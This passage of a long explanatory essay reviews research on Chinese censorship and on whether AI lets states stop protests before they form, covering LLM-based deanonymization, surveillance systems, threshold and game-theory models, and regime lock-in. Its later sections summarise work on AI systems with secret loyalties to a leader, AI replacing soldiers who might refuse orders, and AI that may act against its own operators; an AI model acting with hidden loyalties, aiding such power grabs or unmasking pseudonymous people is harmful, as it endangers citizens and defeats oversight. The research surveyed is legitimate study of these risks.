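Collective action potential raised the score by 1.50 points, and a strong political challenge raised it by 1.26. A strong performance challenge made no significant difference on its own, but it raised the score further when the political challenge was also strong. Shao suggests this combined effect explains the strict censorship of the Panama Papers, leaked records that implicated relatives of senior leaders in offshore dealings. The Party had promised to fight corruption, so the story was about both broken promises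 and the top leaders.

In a simple comparison of averages, a strong political challenge added 1.72 points to scenarios with little potential for collective action and 1.00 point to those with a lot. The larger effect in the first group is especially hard to reconcile with the original thesis, because journalists evidently expected censors to protect the Party's standing even when collective action was unlikely.

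But these were journalists' expectations, and the respondents were few and not typical of their profession. About a quarter of the people who read the invitation answered most of the questions, and over two thirds of the respondents worked for commercial newspapers or private websites. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that most journalists share. Shao also defines a political challenge broadly, to include material that merely makes an attack on the Party easier, such as a schoolchild's letter to Xi Jinping about his weight, which censors quickly removed.

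Both fears also show up outside China. *When Do Private Actors Engage in Censorship?* (2021), an experiment on private media firms in Russia, found that the firms censored outsiders' advertisements that used anti-regime language and those that called for collective action, even when the action was not political. No official had to read the advertisements, because the firms were guessing what might get them into trouble. They seem to have thought that either criticism or a harmless gathering could.

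### Private chats and detailed articles

The original studies covered public posts. Much Chinese conversation has since moved to WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where people write to friends and groups. Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment there and found that censors treated criticism of the government and calls for collective action "with equal hostility". They also found signs that people were involved in the censorship, so crude software probably doesn't fully explain the result.

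This is surprising if censors care only about large crowds, since a chat group has a small audience. Chwe's argument about close friends offers a possible reason. Members of a group can often tell who else has read a message, and they know one another well enough to act on it. A complaint that would go unnoticed among millions of public posts might give twenty colleagues a shared grievance. Equal treatment would also fit a government that dislikes criticism wherever it appears and has had more success in removing it from WeChat.

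WeChat also lets people and companies publish articles to subscribers. *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point* (Tai and Fu, 2020) compared 2,280 pairs of these articles, each with one that censors had removed and a similar one that remained online. The comparison controlled for an article's topic and the account that published it. Censors were more likely to remove more specific articles. They also removed some articles about international trade that revealed conflicts, even when the articles supported the government.

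Tai and Fu explain this with the idea of a focal point, which Truex applied to political anniversaries. An article that names an official, a factory and a date directs readers to the same case, whereas a general complaint about greedy officials gives them nothing in particular to discuss. But detail also makes an accusation more believable and gives the named official a personal reason to want the article removed. The removal of pro-government articles is evidence against a simple version of state critique theory, but the preference for removing detailed articles is only weak evidence of whether censors were worried about embarrassment or organisation.

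### What changed after 2013

The government's campaign against popular bloggers became much harsher in August 2013, a month after King and colleagues finished the last round of their experiment. *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (Ng, 2015) traces the campaign to February, when Lu Wei, the head of the state internet office, invited celebrity bloggers to dinner. He later pressed them to help stop online rumours. In August the authorities issued guidelines for how online celebrities should behave, and police arrested Charles Xue, a finance blogger with 12 million followers who also wrote about inequality. New rules in September made it a crime even to repost false information.

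An analytics firm that Ng cites found that celebrity bloggers' monthly posts had already fallen by 20 percent between January and August. If fear was the reason, a study of deleted posts could make censors appear to be growing more tolerant, because the boldest critics had stopped writing posts that censors would delete.

Ng then collected more than 36,000 WeChat articles published between June 2014 and March 2015 and checked which ones disappeared. Many of the deleted articles were about government policy, the news and especially corruption. The 2013 study had found that censors mostly left these subjects alone. Ng also looked more closely at 150 deleted articles and found rumours and tabloid gossip, much of it apparently harmless. The sample was not random, and Ng did not claim to have shown that censorship policy had changed. WeChat might have been unusual, or its filters might have stopped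 other kinds of article before publication.

By 2017, censorship on WeChat had become very broad, at least around important political events. Ruan and colleagues tested it before, during and after that October's Communist Party Congress, which greatly strengthened Xi's position. They used a Canadian account to send the text of news stories to a group chat that included an account with a mainland Chinese phone number. When a message failed to arrive, they repeatedly cut the text in half to find the words responsible. WeChat blocked a message containing "Xi Jinping", "strongman politics" and the short name of the Congress without notifying anyone, although each term got through on its own.

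The researchers found 531 blocked combinations. Some referred to power struggles or criticised leaders, but others were neutral mentions of government policies or the Party's own ideology. About a year later, 75.7 percent of them no longer triggered the filter. Ruan and colleagues suspect that official pressure made the company block far more than the government's strategy required. Their results are therefore better evidence of companies' caution than of which posts the leadership feared. The combinations that mentioned Xi were an exception, because WeChat blocked them at higher rates and for longer than other material.

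In December 2013, by contrast, censors had not clearly singled out Xi's critics after his visit to the bun restaurant. The government had probably become less tolerant of jokes and complaints about him by 2017. But the two studies can't show how much less tolerant, because one examined people's posts about the restaurant visit and the other examined keyword filters during the most sensitive week in Chinese politics.

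In *China's Media Censorship*, Tai (2014) examined 1,403 secret directives to the Chinese media and found that, over the years, propaganda officials had banned fewer reports and given instructions on how to cover more of them. Because anonymous journalists leaked the directives, the sample may not be typical. Fewer bans don't necessarily mean less suppression, since an instruction to print only the official version can suppress criticism about as well as a ban, while leaving the subject in the newspapers.

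More recent campaigns have reached beyond politics. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up "negative" emotions. Its targets included posts that set social groups against one another and expressions of pessimism, such as the view that hard work is pointless. Someone who posts that view is not organising anything and may not even be blaming the government, but a government might still fear that millions of such posts would show young people how many others had given up.

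The Chinese authorities also still worry about people gathering. In April 2018 they shut down Neihan Duanzi, an app for jokes and short videos, officially because of vulgar content. It carried little criticism of the government, but its users had begun to meet in person and recognise one another by honking their car horns in code.

Researchers may find later changes harder to follow. Lingua Sinica's *In the Firing Line* reports that Tencent accused FreeWeChat, an archive of deleted WeChat posts, of copyright infringement and unfair competition, and that the archive's hosting provider complied with Tencent's demand to shut the site down. GreatFire, the monitoring group that runs the archive, denied the allegations.

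### Making censorship look ordinary

Yang (2024), in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, examined around 28 million posts removed by Chinese censors. Most had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects, according to *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of the journal article Yang later published from this research. Neither of the two rival theories predicts this, since both assume that censors mostly target what the state has reason to fear.

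Yang argues that removing harmless material makes censorship seem like a normal part of running the internet. In two survey experiments in China, some people learned that censors removed only political content, while others learned that they also removed non-political content. The second group expressed more support for both censorship and the regime. Respondents may have hidden their real opinions, but both groups had the same reason to hide them, so fear alone would not obviously explain the difference. Yang also found that people who took part in censorship supported it more.

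A deletion can make readers suspect that a post was important. If gossip and advertisements also disappear every day, a missing post about a strike stands out less, and a reader has less reason to think that others have noticed. The experiments don't show that Chinese leaders planned this effect. Companies that delete too much out of caution could produce it by accident.

Yang's research also includes articles about liberal democracies from 2018 to 2022. Censors seem to have focused on limiting what readers could learn about democratic institutions. An article on how another country elects its mayors shows readers an alternative to one-party rule, even if it doesn't criticise China or call for protest. Removing it therefore fits Shao's idea that censors target political challenges better than the idea that they target crowds.

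### Punishing critics for something else

Critics risk worse than having their posts deleted. In September 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had long criticised the government, to 18 years in prison for corruption. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu, 2026) is named for the practice of charging dissidents with crimes unrelated to their politics. Jennifer Pan also worked on both of the original censorship studies.

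China has sweeping laws against undermining the state, so it could charge critics with political crimes. But Pan and colleagues argue that an ordinary criminal charge damages the reputation for honesty and decency that critics need to attract supporters. The charge is often true. Governments can leave tax rules or other laws so vague that many people break them, then prosecute the few who cause trouble. Even supporters who suspect a political motive may disagree about whether to defend someone who did evade taxes.

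In 2022 the researchers tested this in a survey experiment with 1,065 people in China. When a dissident faced a non-political charge rather than a political one, respondents thought worse of the dissident's morals, were less willing to dissent on the person's behalf, and were more likely to support the punishment. Critics of the regime also became more inclined to censor themselves, particularly those with looser moral standards, who presumably had more to hide.

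The researchers then looked at millions of Weibo posts from before and after the 2013 crackdown. Among arrested critics, those with more followers were more likely to face non-political charges, and those who did received less public sympathy. But famous people may also have more money and more complicated private lives, which give police more to find, so the data on real arrests are weaker evidence about cause than the experiment. Both still indicate that counting only convictions for political crimes would make the government look more tolerant of criticism than it is.

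These cases are evidence that the state punishes criticism, since many of the targets were known for their writing and had not led protests. They also support part of the original thesis, because the punishment appears to increase with the size of the critic's audience, and it keeps that audience from rallying.

### When a complaint brings people together

The two theories are hard to separate because people also learn about one another from public criticism. Suppose a woman writes that the tap water in her district smells of chemicals. Her neighbours have already noticed the smell, so they learn little from the post itself. But if 50,000 people share it and the count is visible, each neighbour learns that the others are angry too, and that they can all see the same count. The post creates something close to common knowledge without mentioning a meeting or a march. In Kuran's model, it also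 raises the share of people everyone expects to oppose the government openly.

A censor who deletes a post criticizing a water company may want to spare the company embarrassment or prevent a protest outside its offices. If all popular criticism counts as having the potential to bring people together, then no deletion of a popular complaint could be evidence against collective action potential theory.

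A better test would post the same complaint to audiences of different sizes. If censors remove it when the author has four million followers but not when the author has 40, they are responding to its reach. If they remove it in both cases, they object to its content. The 2014 experiment came close, but the researchers posted from new accounts, which can't have had many followers. It therefore showed that censors tolerated attacks on policy from people with few readers, but not whether they would tolerate the same words from someone as widely read as Charles Xue.

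Weibo's internal censorship logs, which a former employee leaked, contain an instruction that separates news from organising more finely than either theory does. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, managers told censors to allow news of the strike but to hide posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and to report whoever wrote them.

These objections narrow the original thesis but don't overturn it. The claim that criticism makes no difference is too strong, and a change of policy after 2013 can't fully explain the evidence against it, because Gueorguiev and Malesky's objection concerns the 2011 posts. The evidence still supports the claim that Chinese censors are especially likely to suppress material that could help people act together, even if it praises the government. They tolerate criticism only under some conditions, and complaints about public services are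 safer than challenges to the Party's right to rule. A critic with a large following can be in danger without calling for a protest, and the state has probably tolerated less criticism under Xi.

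## The case that AI lets states stop organising before it starts

Whatever Chinese censors were looking for, the government needed a great many people to look for it. Some researchers and AI executives expect AI to take over much of that work, which could let a state break up a protest movement before the movement exists. Their argument has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

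| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Suppression has needed a lot of people | Observed |
| AI can link accounts to real people, map their contacts, read private messages and rank people by risk | Partly observed; reading and judging a whole country's messages is a forecast |
| Police can therefore act before a protest forms | Police already do this by hand; that AI makes it much more effective is an inference |
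| Rulers come to depend on fewer people who might refuse orders | An inference for surveillance; replacing soldiers and police would need AI that is not yet in use |
| A regime could then last indefinitely | Would need AI that is not yet in use |

### The people behind the censorship

In 2013 King and colleagues reported that a single Chinese website employed up to 1,000 censors. The work also involved 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, and 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members", people, often officials, who post on the government's behalf. These are rough estimates, based partly on anonymous interviews. Officials and companies also had to agree on what to remove and then tell tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

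King and colleagues thought people must be making the decisions, because no known machine learning method came close to the accuracy they observed. A keyword search for Zengcheng, where migrant workers had rioted, would also find posts about the local lychee harvest, so somebody had to read the posts to tell them apart. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now easily make that distinction.

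*China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) describes a trend towards automated censorship. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) say that the Chinese government uses AI to automate censorship, predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates.

The savings may matter most outside China. A government that now shuts down the internet because it can't afford thousands of censors could use AI to remove calls to protest while keeping the economy online. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Ryan, notes that China's tools are already reaching other countries.

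But even if AI makes text cheaper to read, censorship may not become cheaper. For *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Truex interviewed Roberts and Pan, who co-wrote the original censorship studies. Pan pointed out that the same models also produce text, so a government may have far more to sort through. She thought it was too early to know which effect would be larger.

### Finding the organisers

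To stop a protest in advance, police need to find people as well as posts, and people who organise online often use pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent, a program that independently carries out a task over many steps, could identify the person behind an account. The researchers chose 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. It declined to guess about most of the others.

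Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, so a police force could check 100,000 accounts for at most 400,000 dollars. Lermen and colleagues don't think the agent used any clue that a skilled investigator would have missed. Pseudonyms used to protect most people because an investigation took hours, and few people were worth that much time.

The people in this test had not been hiding, however, and the researchers say most pseudonymous users would be much harder to identify. When they tried partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 out of 33, as far as they could check. They also built a more systematic method for matching two large sets of profiles. When tuned so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45 percent of Hacker News users to LinkedIn, compared with 0.1 percent for an older technique. It matched only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across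 different film forums. Most of these tests also assumed that every account had a match in the data. Police looking for someone who isn't in their database would be more likely to pick out the wrong person.

Some governments already combine records to decide whom to watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in use around the world, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags residents of Xinjiang for police attention, and Russia's Sfera, a facial recognition system on the Moscow metro. Pooling administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment was one feature that made such systems useful for repression. The paper relies on public information about secretive programmes, so it is hard to judge how well these systems rank people or how often the police act on the rankings.

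*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users also drafted promotional material explaining how the tool's output could reach Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad, and analysed screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. Promotional material can exaggerate, so the case is better evidence that somebody wanted such a tool than that it worked.

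Private messages used to present a different problem, because agencies could collect more than they could read. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden exposed the mass collection of data by the US National Security Agency, the agency could show Congress only that the programme had helped it catch one donation of 8,500 dollars to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks AI has removed this limit, and imagines how an American government might use it against a protest:

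1. Agencies match the accounts that announce the protest to real names, using data they have legally bought, and trace their contacts.
2. AI personas with months of ordinary posts behind them join the Signal and Telegram groups where residents are organising, and report the meeting places.
3. The police load the organisers' faces into recognition systems before anyone reaches the street.

Encryption would not help much in this scenario, because the informer is a member of the group. Ball says that all the technology exists but that the scenario is hypothetical. Even if each part works somewhere, the whole chain could fail. For example, a mistake in matching names would send police after the wrong person and that person's contacts.

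Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system and read all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and help the government crush disloyalty before it spreads. No AI in use does this, and one that did would have to work out the views of people who write cautiously because they know it is reading their messages.

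### Ten instigators and ninety followers

A small example in the style of Granovetter shows how much a government gains from finding the organisers. In a crowd of 100, ten people will protest even if no one else does. Each of the other ninety has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they join. The thresholds run from 1 to 90, with one person at each. The ten begin, the ten people with the lowest thresholds join them, and the protest grows by ten at a time until it includes everyone.

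Suppose the police detain nine of the ten in advance. The remaining one begins, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and the protest still grows to 91 people, though more slowly, which gives the police time to react. If the police detain all ten, the protest never starts.

Now suppose the police detain nobody, but people hear that cameras will identify everyone who attends. The ten instigators don't care, but each of the other ninety now wants ten more companions than before, so their thresholds run from 11 to 100. The ten begin, but nobody else will join a crowd of ten, so the protest stops there. If fear had raised the thresholds by only nine, all 100 would still have joined.

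Arrests and fear can also work together. Let d be the number of instigators the police detain and f the number by which fear raises everyone else's threshold. The protest does not spread if the remaining instigators are fewer than the lowest threshold in the crowd:

10 − d < 1 + f, which for whole numbers means d + f ≥ 10.

Five arrests and a rise of five therefore stop the protest from spreading, just as ten arrests do.

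Fear has a practical advantage over arrests, which work here on their own only if the police find all ten instigators. If the police have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. At the 67 percent success rate from the Hacker News test, that falls to about 2 percent. Fear affects ninety people at once, even if the police don't know any of their names and the cameras work poorly, as long as people believe the cameras work well.

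Surveillance could also weaken the protection of a crowd. A camera system might identify 10,000 marchers almost as easily as ten, and the police could visit them at home over the following weeks. Courts and prisons can handle only so many people, so being in a large crowd would still offer some safety unless the punishment were also automatic, such as a fine or a travel ban.

The sharp difference between ten protesters and 100 comes from the exact spacing of the thresholds, and a little randomness would blur it, as Macy and Evtushenko found. Surveillance might also make some people angry enough to join sooner. Only evidence from real protests can show whether surveillance raises thresholds overall.

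### When both sides have the technology

Unlike the ninety followers in this example, real activists benefit from new technology and make their own plans. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use game theory to examine what happens when digital technology helps both the government and its opponents. They study preventive repression, meaning anything a government does to reduce the risk that opponents will threaten its power, including surveillance, censorship and preemptive arrests.

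In their model the government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. Neither sees the other's choice first. S(r) is the probability that the government stops the opposition from organising at all. If it fails, G(p) is the probability that the opposition brings it down. Therefore

probability that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p).

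Each side wants to win and dislikes spending effort. Better technology, t, makes additional effort cheaper for both.

A government that expects more organising represses more, because it is in greater danger, while an opposition that expects more repression organises less, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore gives the government two reasons to repress more, since repression becomes easier and its opponents become more dangerous. The effect on the opposition is mixed, because organising also becomes easier but is more likely to be suppressed. In every version of the model, better technology increases both preventive repression and the chance that the government stops its opponents from organising.

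Dragu and Lupu also work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs of effort are r²/2t and p²/2t. Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which gives

- r = tp for the government
- p = t(1 − r) for the opposition.

Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), with these results:

| Level of technology (t) | Chance that the government prevents organising | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Overall chance that the government falls |
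|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

As the level of technology rises, the government at first becomes more likely to fall, but above about 0.58 it becomes safer. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition's effort keeps rising while its chance of success falls.

Some technologies mainly help one side. Dragu and Lupu suggest that a messaging app might help only the opposition, while facial recognition might help only the government. Even the app leads to more preventive repression, because the government prepares for stronger opponents. A government would rather block a technology that helps only its opponents, so rulers who can choose which technologies to allow are in the strongest position. China has some of this power over AI. In the interview with Truex, Roberts noted that the government can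 block ChatGPT and steer most people towards domestic models, which Pan said are legally required to censor their answers.

The model has important limits. It treats the opposition as a single player, so it doesn't separate the difficulty of getting people to trust one another to turn up from the rest of the cost of organising. It also assumes that technology never makes repression more expensive, which Pan was unsure about. And t has no real-world units, so nobody can use the model to tell whether AI has moved a particular country past the turning point.

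Roberts and Pan both doubted that AI favours rulers from the outset. People once expected social media to bring democracy, but both citizens and governments learned to use it. Roberts described a cat-and-mouse game in which people find out how the government watches them and change their behaviour. Dragu and Lupu's model allows for this response, but still predicts that fewer opposition movements like Solidarity in communist Poland will start to organise.

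If they are right, successful prevention will be easy to miss. A state that stops people from organising has no crowds to shoot at, so a decline in violence against protesters could mean that repression has become more effective. Researchers who study only movements that managed to organise would also underestimate how much technology helps the government.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

Dragu and Lupu count the agents who carry out repression among its costs, because rulers must pay them and cannot be sure they will obey. Sina Weibo, for example, failed to carry out some censorship directives. Roberts told Truex that AI might reduce this problem in surveillance, because a government could rely on a machine instead of people with their own interests.

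Soldiers and police can do a regime more damage than a reluctant censor can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, describes two ways they restrain a government. If it does too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Amodei similarly argues that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need human help, and there is often a limit to how inhumane people will be. One of his main fears about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

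*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Anyone trying to take over a country has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to a particular leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. These could threaten democracies as well as autocracies.

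Replacing human soldiers with drones would matter to protesters because uprisings often succeed when troops refuse to shoot. Refusing orders is also a coordination problem, since a soldier who disobeys alone faces punishment but may be fairly safe if the whole unit disobeys. A protest movement can try to convince soldiers that others will refuse too, but it has no comparable way to influence a fleet of drones.

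Software already does some of the work of informers and censors, but replacing an army would require far more capable machines. People would still have to build, repair and update them. Rulers could watch and pay a few hundred engineers more easily than a million soldiers, but each engineer would have more power to sabotage the system.

The argument also assumes that the AI would obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because it may break the law or work against the regime. A government can't frighten an AI agent with prison or inspire it with patriotism. If AI also takes over people's jobs, the regime could face large numbers of unemployed and resentful citizens. This objection is serious for plans that rely on autonomous machines, but much weaker for software that only matches faces or sorts messages.

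### Making a regime permanent

Preventing organised opposition can prolong a regime, but rulers still grow old, and their successors may want something different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, argues that AI could reduce this risk too. Besides finding dissenters in vast amounts of data, a regime could staff itself with AI supporters, whose permanent loyalty would be much easier to ensure than people's. A government that ruled the whole world would also have no rival state to bring it down.

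Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the most detailed case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that can do virtually any mental work a person can. Lock-in means that a set of values or an institution becomes so secure that nothing is likely to change it. They argue that a regime could achieve this in stages:

1. It records its goals in great detail, perhaps by preserving AI systems that understand them, and keeps many digital copies.
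2. It compares the copies regularly and repairs any that have changed, so the goals don't drift as they do between human generations.
3. It gives the work of government to AI systems that pursue those goals, and checks their behaviour against the preserved originals.
4. It uses the same systems to prevent rebellion and defend itself against outsiders.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it. They also assume that developers will have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

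Better surveillance alone would be far from enough to make a regime permanent. A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling in any decade has about a 60 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the risk to 1 percent a decade, those chances would rise to about 90 percent and 37 percent. Permanence would require a risk very close to zero, including the risk from the regime's own officials and machines. But a government doesn't have to last forever to do great harm. If it stayed in power for an extra fifty years, most of the people who might have organised against it would die in that time.

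## The case that repression weakens its own AI

A government that wants AI to find its opponents has to train it on examples. Repression makes those examples worse, because frightened people hide their views by keeping quiet or hinting at what they mean in slang that outsiders won't follow. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University (not the Yang who studied the removal of harmless posts), calls this the authoritarian data problem. If he is right, the governments most eager to use AI against their citizens will have the least reliable AI for doing so.

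When people hide their views, a regime's software may not recognise a dangerous message, and its leaders may not realise that people are angry. AI trained on text from the rest of the world could help a lot with the first problem but much less with the second.

### Training a censor on censored speech

Yang tested the idea on ten million Weibo posts. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang scored the posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. This brought the experiment close to the methods of working censors. Farrell does not know how Yang obtained the model.

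In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. Accuracy dropped further in times of crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to an earlier summary of the research that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Giving the AI more domestic posts made almost no difference to its accuracy, but adding posts from Twitter, where Chinese speakers discussed similar subjects without Chinese censors, improved it significantly.

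An invented example shows how these results could have a single cause. Suppose there are ten common ways to call people to a protest, and a model recognises only the ones in its training data. After years of censorship, people dare to use just two of them. In quiet times the model catches every call, because nobody uses the other eight. In a crisis, people use all ten equally often, and the model catches only 20 percent of the calls. Training it on another ten million domestic posts would mostly add more examples of the same two. Adding posts from Twitter might supply four of the missing eight, so the model would catch 60 percent. It would still miss the last four, which might be mainland slang that nobody abroad uses.

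Yang's abstract doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy. Missing 5 percent of protest calls instead of 3 percent would be a minor problem for a censor, but missing half of them during an uprising could bring the government down. It is also doubtful that people simply reveal their true preferences in a crisis, because in Kuran's model some private supporters of the government start hiding their support once the opposition looks strong. But Yang's argument requires only that people suddenly write things they didn't write before.

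Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is less sure that foreign data helps much. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law points out that political slang on Weibo or WeChat may look nothing like posts on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to label examples would often miss the meaning. Law also says that in simulations, foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result if foreign posts repair part of the damage. Law still advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors more examples of coded language.

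Slang is harder to hide from censors when it is used to organise a large protest, however. Twenty friends can keep a code secret, but one that brings thousands of strangers to the same square has to be easy to understand, so censors can learn it too. In the protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. The sheets worked because everyone soon knew what they meant, including the censors. New symbols probably give organisers some time before censors respond, which may be enough if a crowd has already formed.

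### What leaders stop hearing

Rulers want to stop their opponents from mobilising, but they also want to know what their citizens think. Farrell explains that these aims conflict because the silence Kuran described misleads the government too. Some authoritarian governments therefore run opinion polls whose results only officials may see, or let citizens submit petitions. The tolerance for complaints that King and colleagues found on Chinese social media may serve the same purpose.

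The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would help dictators out of this difficulty, because they could gather all the information in one place and have machines analyse it. In a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied that the problem is political, because officials whose careers depend on a statistic will tamper with it before the data reaches any machine. They also argued that AI's biases would do more harm under authoritarian rule. If software sends police to one district, they will record more offences there, and the new records will make the district look even more dangerous. In a freer country, a newspaper or a court might expose the mistake. Farrell later described the article's claims as plausible rather than proven, and saw Yang's experiment as evidence for a very similar argument.

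Roberts and Yang had earlier found that censored text can distort what a machine learns about politics. In *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship’s Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the AI policy research centre GovAI, Roberts describes comparing two Chinese online encyclopedias. Contributors to the Chinese edition of Wikipedia, which is blocked in China, write without censorship. Baidu Baike is available in China and has strict rules about political entries. For example, users can't create an entry on the Tiananmen movement of 1989.

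Their method relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar numbers. They took about 100 words for each of several political subjects and calculated, for each word,

lean = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words.

Words about democracy, freedom, elections and collective action had more negative associations in embeddings trained on Baidu Baike than in those trained on Wikipedia, while words about surveillance, social control and the Communist Party had more positive ones. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people in mainland China to check whether this difference reflected what people there believe. Neither encyclopedia matched the respondents' associations consistently better than the other. Software trained on Baidu Baike would therefore pick up attitudes closer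 to the government's, which would mislead an official who took them for public opinion.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) extends this argument to the people who run the systems. Local officials may suppress alerts or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate how well it works. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. The false codes would have misled anyone using them to track infections, but the case also shows that a corrupted system can be useful to the people who control it.

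Poor information doesn't necessarily bring a government down. One reader of Farrell's essay objected that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good data about public opinion, relying on reports from local officials and informers. The Shah of Iran, however, misjudged his opponents until it was too late. Ignorance probably matters most when a government also lacks the loyal police or the unity to recover from a surprise.

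### A thousand organisers among ten million people

Organisers are rare, which makes them hard to find even with very good data. Suppose a region of ten million people includes 1,000 organisers, and the police have a detector that flags 99 percent of organisers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 organisers. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, or 99,990, so only about one flagged person in a hundred will be an organiser.

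The general formula is

share of flagged people who are organisers = ps / [ps + (1 − p)e],

where p is the share of organisers in the population, s is the chance that the detector flags an organiser, and e is the chance that it flags somebody else. When p is tiny, the second term in the brackets swamps the first unless e is tiny too.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same rate of one in 10,000, and argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic. That is true only if accuracy stays the same. A detector that wrongly flagged just one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 99,990. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that accuracy can keep rising, because people change their behaviour once they know what the police look for.

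A second check would also help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Suppose the police run everyone the detector flagged through another test of equal accuracy:

| Checks | Organisers still flagged | Others still flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Two, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 10,900 | 8% |

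A third independent check would leave about 970 organisers and 10 others. But real checks are unlikely to be independent. An organiser's brother, for example, might phone the organiser every day, live at the same address and have been near the last meeting. Software that analyses phone records will flag him, and so will software that analyses location data. A human reviewer who sees both flags may be inclined to agree. Evidence of a different kind, such as from a search of his flat, takes much longer to gather.

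Even so, the first check saves a lot of work by clearing 99 percent of the population. Spending an hour on each of the 100,980 flagged people would occupy about fifty officers for a year, which a region of ten million people could staff. If the software produced an entirely new list every week, the same checking would need about 2,600 officers, which is closer to the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian predict. They accept that AI can sort leads for people to review.

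The police can also avoid the problem by searching only part of the population. Roberts told Truex that China collects data especially on people with a history of dissent and follows their movements. Suppose the police look only at 10,000 people in touch with known dissidents, and 500 of those 10,000 are organisers. The same detector flags 495 organisers and 95 others, so 84 percent of the people it flags are organisers. But it finds none of the other 500 organisers, who are outside that group. In the earlier crowd of ten instigators and ninety followers, missing even one instigator could let the protest grow to 91 people, unless fear had also raised everyone else's threshold.

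The arithmetic therefore matters most when a government hopes to find unknown organisers in a whole population and arrest them because software flagged them. It matters less for censoring posts, because calls to protest may be common during a crisis and wrongly deleting a post does the government little harm.

### Whether a regime minds accusing the innocent

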